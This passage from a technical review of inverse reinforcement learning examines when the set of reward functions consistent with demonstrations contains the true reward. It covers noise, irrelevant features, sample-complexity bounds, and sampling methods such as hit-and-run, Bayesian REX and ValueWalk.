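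Real demonstrators don't choose at random, and this makes contradictions rarer. *Estimating the probability that a given vector is in the convex hull* (2021) recounts a 2001 proof by Wagner and Welzl that random vectors drawn independently from any single continuous distribution contradict each other at most as often as Wendel's formula implies. If the measured constraints are drawn this way, 2d of them have a common solution at least half the time, no matter how many are false.

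Statisticians have studied how many constraints it takes to expose the errors in logistic regression, where the usual estimate of the weights doesn't exist if some non-zero weight vector fits every observation. Candès and Sur (2018), in *The Phase Transition for the Existence of the Maximum Likelihood Estimate*, proved that when the features are normally distributed and numerous, there is a sharp threshold in the number of observations per feature. Such a vector almost always exists below the threshold and almost never above it. If the outcomes are pure noise, the threshold is two, in line with Wendel. The more strongly the features predict the outcome, the more observations it takes before contradictions appear. Simulations with 4,000 observations closely matched the predicted threshold, and *The existence of maximum likelihood estimate* (2019) extends the result to many other models of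 binary choice.

If constraints are false at random 1% of the time, Candès and Sur's formula gives a threshold of about 6.7 constraints per feature, above which the set is usually empty. An observer with ten per feature would therefore usually know that something was wrong. An observer with five per feature would usually find a nonempty set and see no sign of a problem, but with fifty features that set would contain the true reward only 8% of the time. Measurement error is harder to notice, because the false constraints are mostly close calls that a slightly different reward can satisfy. With a hundred features and σ = 0.05, the threshold is only about four constraints per feature, but 15% of the constraints are false. An observer with 300 constraints would usually find a reward that satisfied all of them, including around 45 that were false.

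### How realistic are random directions and independent errors?

The probability that the true reward stays in the set depends heavily on the assumption that errors are independent. Suppose instead that errors come only from faulty recordings, and that 1% of the time a fault makes all 500 constraints false at once. Each constraint is still false 1% of the time, but the true reward stays in the set 99% of the time instead of 0.7%.

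In practice, constraints often share some of their error. When Huang and colleagues compare whole policies, the demonstrator's feature expectations appear in every constraint. If the estimate of those expectations is the only source of error and the constraints have no slack, the true reward stays in the set exactly when the estimate doesn't understate the demonstrator's return. With symmetrical errors, this happens half the time, regardless of the number of features.

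The number of features can also overstate the size of the problem, because only linearly independent features matter. Brown and colleagues point out that if one feature is a weighted sum of others, an observer can drop it without changing which policies count as aligned. If a hundred measurements of a park are all weighted sums of the same five quantities, the problem effectively has five features. This holds only if the measurement errors obey the same relationships. If an observer measures all hundred separately, small errors will break those relationships, and the noise will add the extra dimensions back. Correlation alone doesn't reduce the count. In Candès and Sur's result, the threshold for contradictions is the same however strongly the features are correlated, as long as none is redundant.

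With few features and plenty of data, imperfect estimates may not exclude the true reward. Prasad and colleagues simulated an agent trying to reach the top right corner of a map, with equal true weights on its two coordinates. They took 1,000 trajectories from a biased version of the agent and tested whether a range of weights fit them within a tolerance. A loose tolerance admitted half of the weights they tested, while a much tighter one admitted only the true weights. But the example has just two features, so it doesn't show what would happen with a hundred. More data also reduces only the errors that average out, which excludes errors caused by a wrong model of how people choose.

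### Experiments with irrelevant features

In *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, Tien, He and colleagues (2022) tested how irrelevant features affect a learned reward. They trained neural networks to predict which of two trajectories a simulated user would prefer. Then they trained a robot to maximise the learned reward and scored its behaviour by the true one. The trajectories came from an expert policy mixed with varying amounts of random action, and the largest dataset had 52,326 comparisons.

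In the Reacher task, a two-jointed arm has to move its tip to a target. The true reward depends only on the distance to the target and the force applied. The network's input was 13 numbers, 8 of them distractors, such as the angles of the joints and how fast they were turning. The network predicted 96.6% of unseen comparisons correctly, but a robot trained on its reward reached the target only 10% of the time, compared with 83% for a robot trained on the true reward. The arm folded up and spun instead, because fast movement was weakly correlated with high reward in the training data and the network had learned to reward speed.

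When Tien and colleagues removed all the distractors, the robot performed far better. Its performance fell almost linearly with the number of distractors they left in.

The true reward generated every label in these runs, so it agreed with every comparison, with or without distractors. A strict consistent set would always have contained it, so these runs don't show that extra features push the true reward out of the set. The distractors made the ambiguity worse by giving the network more ways to fit the data with a wrong reward, and the network learned a wrong one.

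Removing distractors didn't help in a second task, in which a robot feeds a patient with a spoon. The main problem was a relevant feature, the position of the spoon relative to the mouth. Nearly all the training trajectories approached the mouth from the front, so the network learned to reward moving the spoon further in that direction, even past the patient's head. Leaving out relevant features was far more damaging. When the network's inputs left out what happened to the food, the robot's success rate fell from 97% to 4%.

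Tien and colleagues also simulated a user who sometimes prefers the worse trajectory. This user mislabelled 2.7% of the comparisons in a dataset of 7,140 (roughly 195 false constraints) and 2.9% in a dataset of 52,326 (roughly 1,500). Any one of these would have excluded the true reward from a strict set. A neural network can tolerate some wrong labels, but the larger noisy dataset still seemed to produce worse behaviour than the smaller one. Noise and distractors together caused a large loss of performance in the feeding task. Accuracy on unseen comparisons was a poor indicator of this loss, because some networks trained on noisy labels were at least as accurate as those trained on perfect labels but produced robots that did far worse.

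Robots that copy actions without inferring a reward have similar trouble. In *CIVIL*, Dai, Ramirez Sanchez and colleagues (2025) taught a robot arm to make coffee using camera images. If a bowl always stood next to the cup during the demonstrations, the arm could learn to reach for a spot beside the bowl, and it failed once the bowl was gone. The arm did better when the human teachers put markers on the relevant objects and described in words what they were attending to. Dai and colleagues also argue, from an example in linear regression, that the data needed grows exponentially with the number of features. That seems too pessimistic. In ordinary least squares with N examples and d independent, normally distributed features of equal variance, the expected squared error in the weights is proportional to d/(N − d − 1), so increasing N in proportion to d is enough to hold the error steady.

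Neither of these experiments measured whether the true reward was in a consistent set. A small pilot study by Brown and colleagues came closer. They gave their own preferences between pairs of trajectories in a driving simulator, turned the answers into half-space constraints, and checked whether rewards that produced sensible driving satisfied those constraints. Many of these rewards failed at first. More passed when the researchers dropped comparisons in which the two trajectories seemed almost equally good, as we would expect if errors are most common in close comparisons. The test's best accuracy was 72%, compared with 100% for the best tests built from a simulated person's error-free answers. Some rewards may have failed for reasons other than errors in the answers, because the constraints also covered choices between two bad trajectories, and a reward can rank those wrongly and still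 produce good driving. Brown and colleagues also judged by eye whether the driving was sensible, a procedure they call unjustified, and they did not vary the number of features.

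## How many observations does it take to estimate the set?

To write down the half-space constraints exactly, an observer must know which actions the demonstrator takes and where every action leads. The number of observations needed to estimate the set depends on how accurate the estimate must be and which of these the observer still has to learn.

### What counts as an accurate estimate

The Hausdorff distance between two sets is the largest gap between a reward in either set and its nearest neighbour in the other.

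For example, the observer who misjudged the quiet at the third fork got the constraint w₂ ≥ 1.67w₁ instead of w₂ ≥ w₁. If the weights add up to 1, the correct set runs from (0.5, 0.5) to (0.333, 0.667), and the mistaken one runs from (0.375, 0.625) to the same endpoint. If we measure the distance between two rewards by the largest difference in any weight, the reward in the correct set farthest from the mistaken set is (0.5, 0.5), which is 0.125 away, so the Hausdorff distance is 0.125. The true reward, (0.4, 0.6), is also outside the mistaken set, but only 0.025 away.

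Data are random, so no algorithm can guarantee a small error every time. Metelli and colleagues (2023) call an algorithm (ε, δ)-PAC, for "probably approximately correct", if the Hausdorff distance is at most ε with probability at least 1 − δ for every environment and demonstrator. They define the distance between two rewards as their largest difference at any state, action and stage of the task. Rewards lie between −1 and 1, so the largest possible error is 2.

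This guarantee means the true reward is within ε of the estimated set, so an observer who adds every reward within that distance gets a set that contains the true reward with probability at least 1 − δ. The guarantee also limits regret, because for every reward in the exact set, some reward in the estimated set has optimal policies that lose at most an amount proportional to ε times the length of the task. However, the observer doesn't know which reward in the estimated set that is.

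### The cost of learning the environment

Metelli and colleagues prove a lower bound for an observer who already knows the demonstrator's policy and can try any action in any state to see what happens. Each try is one sample. For any (ε, δ)-PAC algorithm, there is an environment in which the expected number of samples is at least of order

H³SA/ε² · (log(1/δ) + S)

S is the number of states, A the number of actions, and H the number of stages in the task. The permitted error is ε, and δ is the permitted probability of exceeding it. The transition probabilities can change from stage to stage. If they stay the same, H³ becomes H².

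The full theorem includes constants:

(1/1024) · H³SA/ε² · (½ log(1/δ) + S/5)

It applies when S ≥ 9, A ≥ 2, H ≥ 12 and δ ≤ 1/32. Here is what it gives for a small and a large problem with ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.01:

| Problem | States | Actions | Stages | Samples needed in the worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 10 | 4 | 20 | At least 134,000 |
| Large | 10,000 | 10 | 100 | At least 20 trillion |

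The number of states, S, appears twice in the formula, so doubling it in the large problem roughly quadruples the bound. Increasing the confidence by reducing δ from one in a hundred to one in a million raises the bound for the same problem by only about 0.2%.

A simple strategy achieves the same rate of growth, apart from logarithmic factors. The observer tries every action once in every state at every stage, and repeats this until the estimates are precise enough. But the constants are very different. For the small problem, the upper bound that Metelli and colleagues prove for this strategy is about 36 billion samples, roughly 270,000 times the lower bound. We therefore know the rate of growth from these theorems much more precisely than the number of samples needed.

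The two terms in the bracket come from two kinds of difficult environment. In one, a single action leads to a good state slightly more often than the others do, and the observer has to identify that action. This produces the log(1/δ) term. In the other, each action makes half of the possible next states slightly more likely than the other half. The number of ways to divide the states into halves grows exponentially with S, so identifying the right division takes a number of samples proportional to S.

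An observer interested in only one reward would need to know only how the division affects the average return, not the whole division. But the set can contain a reward that is high wherever the observer has overestimated the probabilities and low everywhere else. The estimate has to be accurate for that reward too, so the observer can't rely on errors cancelling out.

The feature dimension d doesn't appear in the bound because the reward is a separate number for each combination of state, action and stage. With billions of states, an observer would hope to need fewer observations by assuming that the reward is a weighted sum of a few features.

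### Restricting the reward can make the set jump

Restricting the reward can make the set harder to estimate. Metelli and colleagues prove that a small error in the transition probabilities moves the set only slightly when the reward is unrestricted. They also show that a small error can move the set a lot when the reward can depend only on the state, as in R(s) = w · φ(s).

In an example adapted from theirs, one path leads to a garden with probability 0.51 and to a road otherwise, while a second path leads to each with probability 0.5. The walker takes the first path, which implies that they like the garden at least as much as the road. An observer who estimates the first probability as 0.49 concludes that the walker likes the road at least as much as the garden. The exact set includes a reward of 1 for the garden and −1 for the road, and the nearest reward in the estimated set gives zero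 to both. The Hausdorff distance between the sets is therefore at least 1, and it would be just as large if the true and estimated probabilities were 0.5001 and 0.4999.

It takes about 10,000 samples to distinguish a probability of 0.51 from 0.5 with reasonable confidence, and about 100 million to distinguish 0.5001 from 0.5, so no number of samples fixed in advance is enough for every environment. Close calls were also why the idealised model with many features excluded the true reward.

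The problem goes away if the reward can also depend on the action. The observer with the wrong probability can then explain the walker's choice by adding a bonus of 0.02 for taking the first path, which changes the reward very little. But allowing this also makes the set larger, and the observer may have wanted to rule out bonuses for taking a particular path.

### Unseen choices

In their 2024 paper on large state spaces, Lazzati and colleagues study linear MDPs, in which rewards and transition probabilities are both weighted sums of d known features of the state and action. With this structure, the amount of data that ordinary reinforcement learning needs depends on d rather than on the number of states.

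By Theorem 3.2 of the paper, any PAC algorithm for estimating the consistent set needs a number of observations of the demonstrator that grows at least in proportion to S, the number of states. This is true even if the demonstrator always takes the same action in the same state and the observer can ask what the demonstrator would do in any state.

Estimating the set can take many observations because of the instability described earlier, in which one changed choice can collapse the set to the zero reward. Suppose shade is the only feature, and a walker takes the shady path at 999 of 1,000 forks and the sunny path at the other. An observer who asks about 900 forks chosen at random has a 10% chance of missing the exception and getting the wrong set.

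No non-zero weight explains this walker's choices, but the same thing can happen with a rational walker when there are three features. If the third weight is fixed at 1, each possible reward is a point on a plane, and each fork corresponds to a straight line across it. Suppose the 1,000 lines form the sides of a regular polygon. If the walker's weights are at the centre, the consistent set is the whole polygon. If their weights are just outside one side, they choose differently at only that side's fork, and the consistent set is a tiny triangle resting on that side. An observer who has asked about only the other 999 forks can't tell which set is correct, and the far side of the polygon is almost its full width away from the triangle.

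In this example, the observer can still keep the true reward in the set by imposing only the 999 constraints they know about. This gives the polygon plus the triangle, which contains the true reward in either case. Theorem 3.2 is about how many observations it takes to find the exact set, and finding a set that contains the true reward can take far fewer. But in longer tasks, the constraints at one state depend on what the demonstrator does later, so a wrong guess about an unseen choice can make an earlier constraint false.

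Lazzati and colleagues also ask whether smoothness would help. It does if the actions the demonstrator chooses in nearby states are assumed to have similar features. The observer can then infer the choice throughout a neighbourhood from one observation, and needs only enough observations to cover the state space with neighbourhoods. These have to be very small if some actions have nearly identical features, so the number of observations can still be enormous. Assuming only that similar states have similar features doesn't help, because the demonstrator may still make different choices in them.

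If the observer already knows the demonstrator's policy and which states the demonstrator reaches, the dependence on S disappears. In that case, Lazzati and colleagues give an algorithm that needs at most on the order of

H⁵d(d + log(1/δ))/ε²

episodes of exploration, ignoring logarithmic factors. An episode is one run through the task. With δ = 0.01, going from 10 features to 100 multiplies the bound by about 70. That is a steep increase, but the bound is the same for ten thousand states as for ten billion.

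Both theorems apply to linear MDPs with the same features, but only one requires the observer to learn the demonstrator's choices. The dependence on S therefore comes from the unseen choices, not from the feature dimension by itself. Assuming that the observer knows the whole policy might be reasonable if the demonstrator is a computer program that the observer can inspect, but nobody has a complete record of what a person would do in every situation. Lazzati and colleagues therefore propose reward compatibility, which measures how close each reward comes to explaining the behaviour instead of requiring an exact fit.

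The set of consistent rewards is infinite, so no algorithm can list all of its members, even when the policy is known. In practice, an observer has to test candidate rewards one at a time or sample them.

### A subset and a superset

Often the observer can't ask questions or explore, and has only a fixed collection of recordings. *Offline Inverse RL* (Lazzati, Mutti and Metelli, 2024) studies an observer with two collections, one of the demonstrator and one of another agent. The other agent takes all of the demonstrator's actions at least some of the time, and may take others. The observer can't learn where an action leads if it never appears in the recordings, no matter how many there are, so learning the exact consistent set is usually impossible.

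Lazzati and colleagues estimate two sets, one contained in the consistent set and one that contains it. The subset holds the rewards that are consistent under every transition model that agrees with the recordings, and the superset holds those that are consistent under at least one. They prove that, with unlimited recordings, no method could learn a larger subset or a smaller superset from the same data.

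With limited recordings, the observer is also unsure about the actions that do appear. An algorithm called PIRLO therefore finds a range of transition probabilities that fit the data. For each candidate reward, it computes the highest and lowest return each action could have within that range.

Suppose, under some reward, the demonstrator's action is worth between 9 and 11 and the alternative is worth between 8 and 10. The reward belongs in the superset because the demonstrator's action at its best (11) is worth more than the alternative at its worst (8). It doesn't belong in the subset, because the demonstrator's action at its worst (9) is worth less than the alternative at its best (10). To belong in either set, a reward has to pass that set's test for every alternative in every state the demonstrator reaches. The algorithm can run these tests efficiently when the number of states is moderate.

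If there are enough recordings to reveal everything the demonstrator does, then with probability at least 1 − δ, the consistent set contains the subset and lies within the superset. If the demonstrator is also optimal, the superset therefore contains the true reward with at least that probability. A small Hausdorff distance doesn't guarantee such containment.

Every reward in the subset makes the demonstrator's policy exactly optimal, but the true reward might not be among them. An observer can use the subset to confirm that a proposed reward fits the behaviour, and the superset to reject one that doesn't. If a reward is in the superset but not the subset, the observer can't tell whether it fits.

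An empty subset and a superset containing every possible reward would satisfy the guarantee but be useless. Lazzati and colleagues therefore also prove that, given enough data, PIRLO's two sets come within ε of the best learnable ones.

The number of recordings needed of the demonstrator doesn't depend on ε, because the observer only needs to see each of the demonstrator's choices at least once. Suppose the rarest choice appears in 1% of recordings. The chance of missing it in n recordings is 0.99ⁿ, which falls below 1% after 459 recordings. If it appears in only 0.01%, the observer needs about 46,000. The containment guarantee also requires more recordings of the other agent, because it adds a term to the bound that grows with H⁶ and is largest when the other agent rarely makes one of the demonstrator's choices.

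The second agent matters because recordings of the demonstrator alone leave a very restrictive subset of the consistent reward functions. Lazzati and colleagues prove that every reward function in this subset must give the demonstrator's action at least as much immediate reward as any alternative. This excludes the true reward function of a walker who puts up with a noisy road to reach a quiet garden, because the walker accepts less immediate reward to get more later. More recordings of the same walker wouldn't fix this, because the observer has to learn where the rejected path leads.

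### Sampling from infinitely many constraints

If states and actions are continuous, like a robot arm's position and the force of its motors, there are infinitely many constraints. Kamoutsi, Schmitt-Förster and colleagues (2024), in *Randomized algorithms and PAC bounds for inverse reinforcement learning in continuous spaces*, use a random sample of these constraints to infer a cost function, a reward function with the sign reversed.

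Their method looks for two functions at once. The first is the cost c(x, a) of taking action a in state x, and the second, u(x), is an estimate of the lowest total cost achievable from state x. Each is a weighted sum of known features. The functions have to satisfy

c(x, a) + γE[u(x′)] − u(x) ≥ −ε for every state x and action a

where x′ is the next state. The left-hand side is the extra cost of taking action a compared with the estimated lowest cost. If it is never negative, then u doesn't overestimate the lowest cost. A second constraint says that the demonstrator's extra costs, discounted and added up over the whole task, come to at most ε. A third fixes the total extra cost over all states and actions at 1, which rules out a cost function that is the same everywhere.

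The method chooses the functions that minimize the slack ε. It enforces the first constraint only at N randomly chosen state-action pairs, which leaves a finite problem that standard software can solve.

Let n be the number of cost features plus the number of features in u, plus one for the slack. A result from the theory of random constraints says that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the solution breaks at most a fraction q of all the constraints if

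N ≥ (2/q) log(1/δ) + 2n + (2n/q) log(2/q)

The fraction is the probability that a newly drawn constraint would be broken. With 9 cost features, 3 features in u, and q and δ both equal to 1%, about 15,000 constraints are enough. With 100 cost features, it takes about 110,000, so the number of constraints needed grows roughly in proportion to n.

This doesn't limit how badly the solution breaks the remaining 1% of constraints. To limit these violations, Kamoutsi and colleagues assume that costs and transition probabilities change smoothly across states and actions. If the solution broke one constraint badly, it would also break those for nearby states and actions, and the share of broken constraints would exceed q. A small enough q therefore ensures that no constraint is broken by more than the slack already in the solution plus a chosen amount.

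The trouble is how small q has to be. In a space with k dimensions, counting those of both the state and the action, a neighbourhood of radius r takes up a fraction of the space proportional to rᵏ. If the permitted shortfall corresponds to a radius of 0.1 and we take q = 0.1ᵏ, the formula gives:

| Dimensions of state and action | Fraction q | Constraints, 9 cost features | Constraints, 100 cost features |
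|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 in 100 | 15,000 | 110,000 |
| 6 | 1 in a million | 390 million | 3 billion |
| 10 | 1 in 10 billion | 6 trillion | 49 trillion |

In the table, the number of constraints grows exponentially with the dimensions of the state and action, and much more slowly with the number of features. But the table assumes that extra features don't make the functions steeper. In the theorem, the steepness can grow with the square root of the number of features, which shrinks the radius. Going from 9 to 100 cost features could therefore multiply the last column by up to a further factor of 11 in two dimensions, and up to 170,000 in ten.

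These are upper bounds, and they can be much higher than necessary. Kamoutsi and colleagues tested the method 1,000 times on a control problem with one state dimension and one action dimension, and found that it needed far fewer constraints than the theorem's bound. They propose drawing more of the sample from places the demonstrator visits, but leave open whether this would avoid the exponential growth.

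As with half-space constraints, leaving out some of these constraints can't exclude the true cost function but can let in others that don't belong in the set. The guarantee about the omitted constraints covers only the one function the method returns. The demonstrator is also only approximately optimal under that function. If the total slack is ε, the demonstrator's cost can exceed the minimum by up to ε(2 − γ)/(1 − γ), which is 3ε for a discount factor of 0.5 and 101ε for a discount factor of 0.99.

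Kamoutsi and colleagues also consider an observer estimating the demonstrator's costs from recordings. With the other constants fixed, the number of recordings their theorem requires grows slightly faster than the number of cost features, so going from 9 to 100 features multiplies the recordings required by about 14 when δ = 0.01. The requirement doesn't depend on the number of states, which is infinite here. This is compatible with Theorem 3.2 because the goal is different. To find one cost function that nearly fits, the observer needs only the demonstrator's average total for each feature, whereas the exact set can depend on what the demonstrator does in every state they reach.

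## Can the set be sampled when there are many features?

Even with a hundred features, some algorithms can sample the consistent set in a reasonable time. Suppose every half-space constraint is correct, so the set contains the true reward. A finite sample will still almost certainly not include a reward close to the true one unless the constraints have already narrowed the set a great deal.

### Grids and rejection sampling

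The simplest method is to choose a few possible values for each weight and test every combination. With m values and d features, there are mᵈ combinations. Ellis, Wigness and colleagues used this method in *Risk Averse Bayesian Reward Learning for Autonomous Navigation from Human Demonstration* (2021) to infer how a human driver valued grass, asphalt and mud from the routes the driver chose for a simulated robot. Each weight could be −2, −1, 0 or 1, which gives 4³ = 64 rewards. They advise using at least as many values as features, so that every feature can have a different weight. This means testing at least ten billion rewards with ten features and about 10⁸⁵ with fifty.

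A coarse grid can also miss most of the set. The three forks in the park imply that w₁ ≤ w₂ ≤ 2w₁. If each weight can only be −2, −1, 0 or 1, the only non-zero reward that satisfies this is (1, 1), on the edge of the wedge, and no reward on the grid has the walker's true ratio of 1.5. Results at the edge of the grid can be misleading too. Ellis and colleagues' method put almost all the probability on a weight of 1 for asphalt, but 1 was the highest value allowed.

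Rejection sampling doesn't need a grid. The observer generates d independent normal numbers, scales the resulting vector to length 1 to get a random direction, and keeps it if it satisfies every constraint. The rewards kept are independent and uniformly distributed over the set. But few are kept, because the acceptance rate equals the fraction of all directions that the set still contains.

Rejection sampling works best when the constraints rule out few directions. The wedge in the park covers 18.4° out of 360°, so the observer keeps about one draw in twenty. Twenty constraints that each fix the sign of a different weight leave 1/2²⁰ of all directions, so the observer needs about a million draws for each reward they keep. (With sign constraints, they could just flip the wrong signs, but this doesn't work for half-spaces in general.) With a hundred features, it takes about a hundred halvings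 to shrink the set to the volume of a 30° cone, and the observer would then need about 10³¹ draws per reward.

### Hit-and-run

A random walk wastes fewer draws because it starts inside the set and stays there. One widely used walk is called hit-and-run. First, limit the length of w to at most 1, so that the cone becomes a bounded convex body, and find any point inside it, for example by linear programming. Then repeat three steps:

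1. Choose a random direction.
2. Find where the line through the current point in that direction enters and leaves the body.
3. Jump to a random point on the segment between the two.

Suppose the walk is at (0.4, 0.6) in the park's wedge and the random direction is horizontal. The constraint w₂ ≤ 2w₁ keeps w₁ at or above 0.3, and w₁ ≤ w₂ keeps it at or below 0.6. The walk picks a number between 0.3 and 0.6, say 0.5. If the next direction is vertical, w₂ can be anything from 0.5 to 0.87, where the vector reaches length 1. After enough steps, the current point is almost equally likely to be anywhere in the body, wherever the walk started.

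The number of steps needed to sample the set is polynomial in d, the number of features. For a convex body that is about equally wide in every direction, the known bounds are of order d³, ignoring logarithmic factors. This gives a factor of 125,000 for 50 features and a million for 100, but the bounds also include large constants.

A consistent set is often much wider in some directions than in others, because the constraints can restrict some combinations of weights to a narrow range and leave others free. In a long, thin set, most random directions soon reach the boundary, so hit-and-run mostly takes short steps. The usual remedy is to stretch the set into a rounder shape before sampling. If two equally good actions have forced an equality between weights, the set has zero volume. Rejection sampling would then keep no samples, and hit-and-run has to choose directions that preserve the equality.

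Finding the ends of the segment takes little computation if the observer has a list of inequalities. If the observer has only a membership test, they have to search for each end by repeated halving. Locating both ends to one part in a thousand takes about 20 tests. With the test that Huang and colleagues use, each test requires solving a planning problem, so 125,000 steps would take about 2.5 million planning runs.

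### Fast sampling does not give coverage

A polynomial-time sampler makes each draw affordable, but it doesn't limit how many draws it takes to get near a particular reward. Before any constraints, the probability that a random direction falls within an angle θ of the true reward is

∫₀^θ sin^(d−2)(t) dt ÷ ∫₀^π sin^(d−2)(t) dt

The directions at angle t from the true reward form a sphere with one dimension fewer and radius sin t, so their number is proportional to sin t raised to the power d − 2. At 30°, sin t is one half, so adding a feature slightly more than doubles the number of draws required.

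| Features | Average draws to land within 30° of a given direction |
|---|---|
| 2 | 6 |
| 5 | 78 |
| 10 | 3,500 |
| 20 | 5 million |
| 50 | 9 × 10¹⁵ |
| 100 | 10³¹ |

An angle of 30° isn't especially demanding. The guide in the park chose the wrong path with a reward only 11° from the walker's.

Constraints help by shrinking the set that the sampler draws from. Each constraint that halves the set without removing anything near the true reward also halves the average number of draws needed. With 50 features, 20 halvings would reduce that average from 9 × 10¹⁵ to about 8 billion at best, and reducing it to a few draws would take roughly 53.

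### A small volume can still be wide

The set can occupy a tiny fraction of all directions and still contain rewards that point in opposite directions. Suppose sign constraints require the first twenty of a hundred weights to be nonnegative. Only about a millionth of all directions satisfy them, but the other eighty weights can take any values. If the first twenty weights are zero, reversing the other eighty gives another member of the set that points in exactly the opposite direction. Both rewards lie on the boundary of the set, but making their first twenty weights slightly positive moves them off it and leaves them almost opposite.

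These pairs are extreme, but two rewards drawn at random from the set don't agree much either. They are typically about 83° apart, compared with 90° if there were no constraints.

A sample can seriously understate the set's width in a given direction, which is the gap between the highest and lowest values that a weight, or a weighted sum of weights, takes across the set. Each of the eighty free weights can be anything from −1 to 1. But when the squares of a hundred weights add up to 1, most of the weights are close to 0.1 in size or smaller. In 100,000 independent draws, one free weight would typically range only from about −0.41 to 0.41. A million draws would extend this to about 0.45 in each direction. An observer who mistook the sampled range for the real one would rule out more than half the possible values without any evidence from the demonstrator.

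Samples are much better for estimating averages. A thousand independent draws estimate the share of reward functions in the set that rank one path above another to within about three percentage points, 95% of the time, regardless of the number of features. If all thousand rank the same path higher, the observer can be fairly confident that less than 0.3% of the set ranks the paths differently, though the true reward could still be in that 0.3%.

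That share also depends on what "evenly spread" means. At the guide's fork, the walker would prefer the shady path if quiet were worth less than 4/3 as much as shade. Rewards that satisfy this fill 44% of the wedge if we spread rewards evenly by angle, but 33% if we spread them evenly by the ratio of quiet's weight to shade's, which runs from 1 to 2. We can't tell from the walker's choices which figure is right.

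### Sampling from a posterior

Bayesian IRL makes this choice explicit. The observer starts with a prior, a probability distribution over rewards, and multiplies each reward's prior probability by the probability of the observed choices under that reward, usually according to the Boltzmann model. Rescaling the results to sum to 1 gives the posterior distribution. A mistake by the demonstrator makes the true reward less probable but can't exclude it, whereas under strict half-space constraints it would.

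*Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Ramachandran and Amir, 2007) introduced this approach with PolicyWalk, a Markov chain Monte Carlo (MCMC) algorithm. The reward is a separate number for each of N states, and the algorithm takes a random walk between neighbouring points on a fine grid of possible rewards. At each step it picks a random neighbour and moves there if the neighbour's posterior probability is higher. Otherwise it moves with a probability equal to the neighbour's posterior probability divided by the current point's. Computing that ratio requires the optimal policy under the new reward. PolicyWalk keeps the old policy until some other action becomes better, then updates it with a few steps of planning.

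They proved that the walk gets within ε of the posterior in a number of steps of order N² log(1/ε). The proof assumes that every reward is equally likely in advance and that no state's reward exceeds a limit R_max that shrinks in proportion to 1/N. Without the second assumption, the bound contains the factor e^(2b), where

b = 2βN·R_max/(1 − γ)

and β is the demonstrator's rationality. With ten states, β = 1, γ = 0.9 and rewards of up to 1, this factor is more than 10¹⁷³.

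Ramachandran and Amir argue that shrinking the rewards isn't really a restriction, because multiplying them all by a constant doesn't change the optimal policy. But rescaling does change how a Boltzmann-rational demonstrator behaves. If rewards shrink by a factor of N while β stays the same, the demonstrator's choices become nearly random and reveal little, so the posterior stays close to the prior and is easy to sample. Multiplying β by N restores both the original behaviour and the exponential factor. The theorem therefore doesn't show that sampling is fast when there are many states and the demonstrator's choices are informative.

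Chan and van der Schaar add in *Scalable Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2021) that the bound doesn't apply to infinite state spaces, and describe it as "rapidly becoming vacuous" for finite approximations of them.

The bound is an upper limit, so the walk may be much faster in practice. Ramachandran and Amir tested PolicyWalk on random problems with 10 to 1,000 states, and its reward estimates were closer to the truth than those of Ng and Russell's method. They estimated the reward by averaging the samples, and an average is the kind of quantity that samples estimate well. To check whether the samples also had the right spread, they compared the samples with rewards that had produced the same behaviour in a 16-state problem. The two sets looked similar on a scatter plot, but the plot covered only two of the 16 states.

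### Avoiding the planning problem

The main obstacle to using Bayesian IRL on larger problems was the computation required for planning. Brown and Niekum (2019), in *Deep Bayesian Reward Learning from Preferences*, estimated that a single posterior sample for an Atari game would take more than ten hours of reinforcement learning. Their alternative generates 100,000 samples in about five minutes on a laptop.

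Brown, Coleman and colleagues (2020), in *Safe Imitation Learning via Fast Bayesian Reward Inference from Preferences*, developed this into a method called Bayesian reward extrapolation, or Bayesian REX. It requires extra information, in the form of preferences between pairs of demonstrations. If Φ_i and Φ_j are the feature totals of two demonstrations, the model gives the probability of preferring j as

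e^(βw·Φ_j) / (e^(βw·Φ_i) + e^(βw·Φ_j))

This formula doesn't contain an optimal policy, so evaluating it requires no planning. The features come from a neural network trained to summarise the game's images. The method then freezes the network and samples only the weights w in its last layer. Since the feature totals don't change, testing a new w takes little more than one dot product for each preference.

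On Atari games, programs trained on the resulting rewards did at least as well as those trained with leading methods that infer a single reward. Brown and colleagues also used the samples to rank policies by risk, and found evidence that this helps detect policies that exploit errors in a learned reward.

Freezing the features makes sampling fast, but the spread of the samples then leaves out any uncertainty about whether those features are the right ones. If the network has failed to represent something the demonstrator cares about, all 100,000 samples will leave it out. The samples are also successive steps of a walk, so neighbouring ones are similar and the set contains less information than 100,000 independent draws would. Even if the samples were independent, and the preferences had not yet narrowed the possibilities, making the 9 × 10¹⁵ draws in the table for 50 features would take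 about 800,000 years at this speed.

Bajgar, Abate and colleagues (2024), in *Walking the Values in Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, avoid repeated planning without asking for preferences. Their method, ValueWalk, samples the optimal long-run value Q(s,a) of each action and then works out the reward:

R(s,a) = Q(s,a) − γE[max Q(s′,a′)]

where s′ is the next state and the maximum is over the actions a′ available there. Getting from rewards to long-run values requires planning, but getting from values to rewards takes one line of arithmetic. The calculation is also smooth enough for the walk to use the slope of the posterior, which lets it make long jumps to points that are still probable. This technique is called Hamiltonian Monte Carlo.

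Bajgar and colleagues compared how long each method took to produce one effective sample, which is as informative as one independent draw. They used grid worlds in which every state has its own unknown reward.

| States | PolicyWalk | PolicyWalk with Hamiltonian Monte Carlo | ValueWalk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 0.86 seconds | 0.80 seconds | 0.20 seconds |
| 36 | 9.00 seconds | 4.18 seconds | 0.71 seconds |
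| 144 | 246.43 seconds | 18.44 seconds | 0.77 seconds |

At these rates, a thousand effective samples for 144 states would take PolicyWalk almost three days and ValueWalk 13 minutes. In the nine-state world, there was no statistically significant difference between the two methods' samples.

These samples also revealed an ambiguity that a single estimate would have hidden. The demonstrator always headed for a corner where the task ended. Some samples gave that corner a positive reward, and others gave it a mildly negative one. Whenever the corner's reward was negative, other states had negative rewards too, so the demonstrator might have been escaping from something worse.

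In principle, ValueWalk can sample the exact posterior when the number of states is finite and the observer knows the transition probabilities. In continuous problems, it uses a neural network to represent the values, and in most of the published tests it used only the single recorded next state to estimate what follows an action. It is also slow, taking between 2 and 19 hours to train on three standard control tasks, including landing a simulated spacecraft.

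### Approximating the posterior

Chan and van der Schaar's method, AVRIL, took one to five minutes on the same control tasks. It replaces sampling with variational inference, which adjusts the mean and variance of a simple distribution, usually a normal one, until it is as close as possible to the posterior. AVRIL does this for the reward in each state, but it learns only one estimate of the long-run values and ties the rewards to that estimate.

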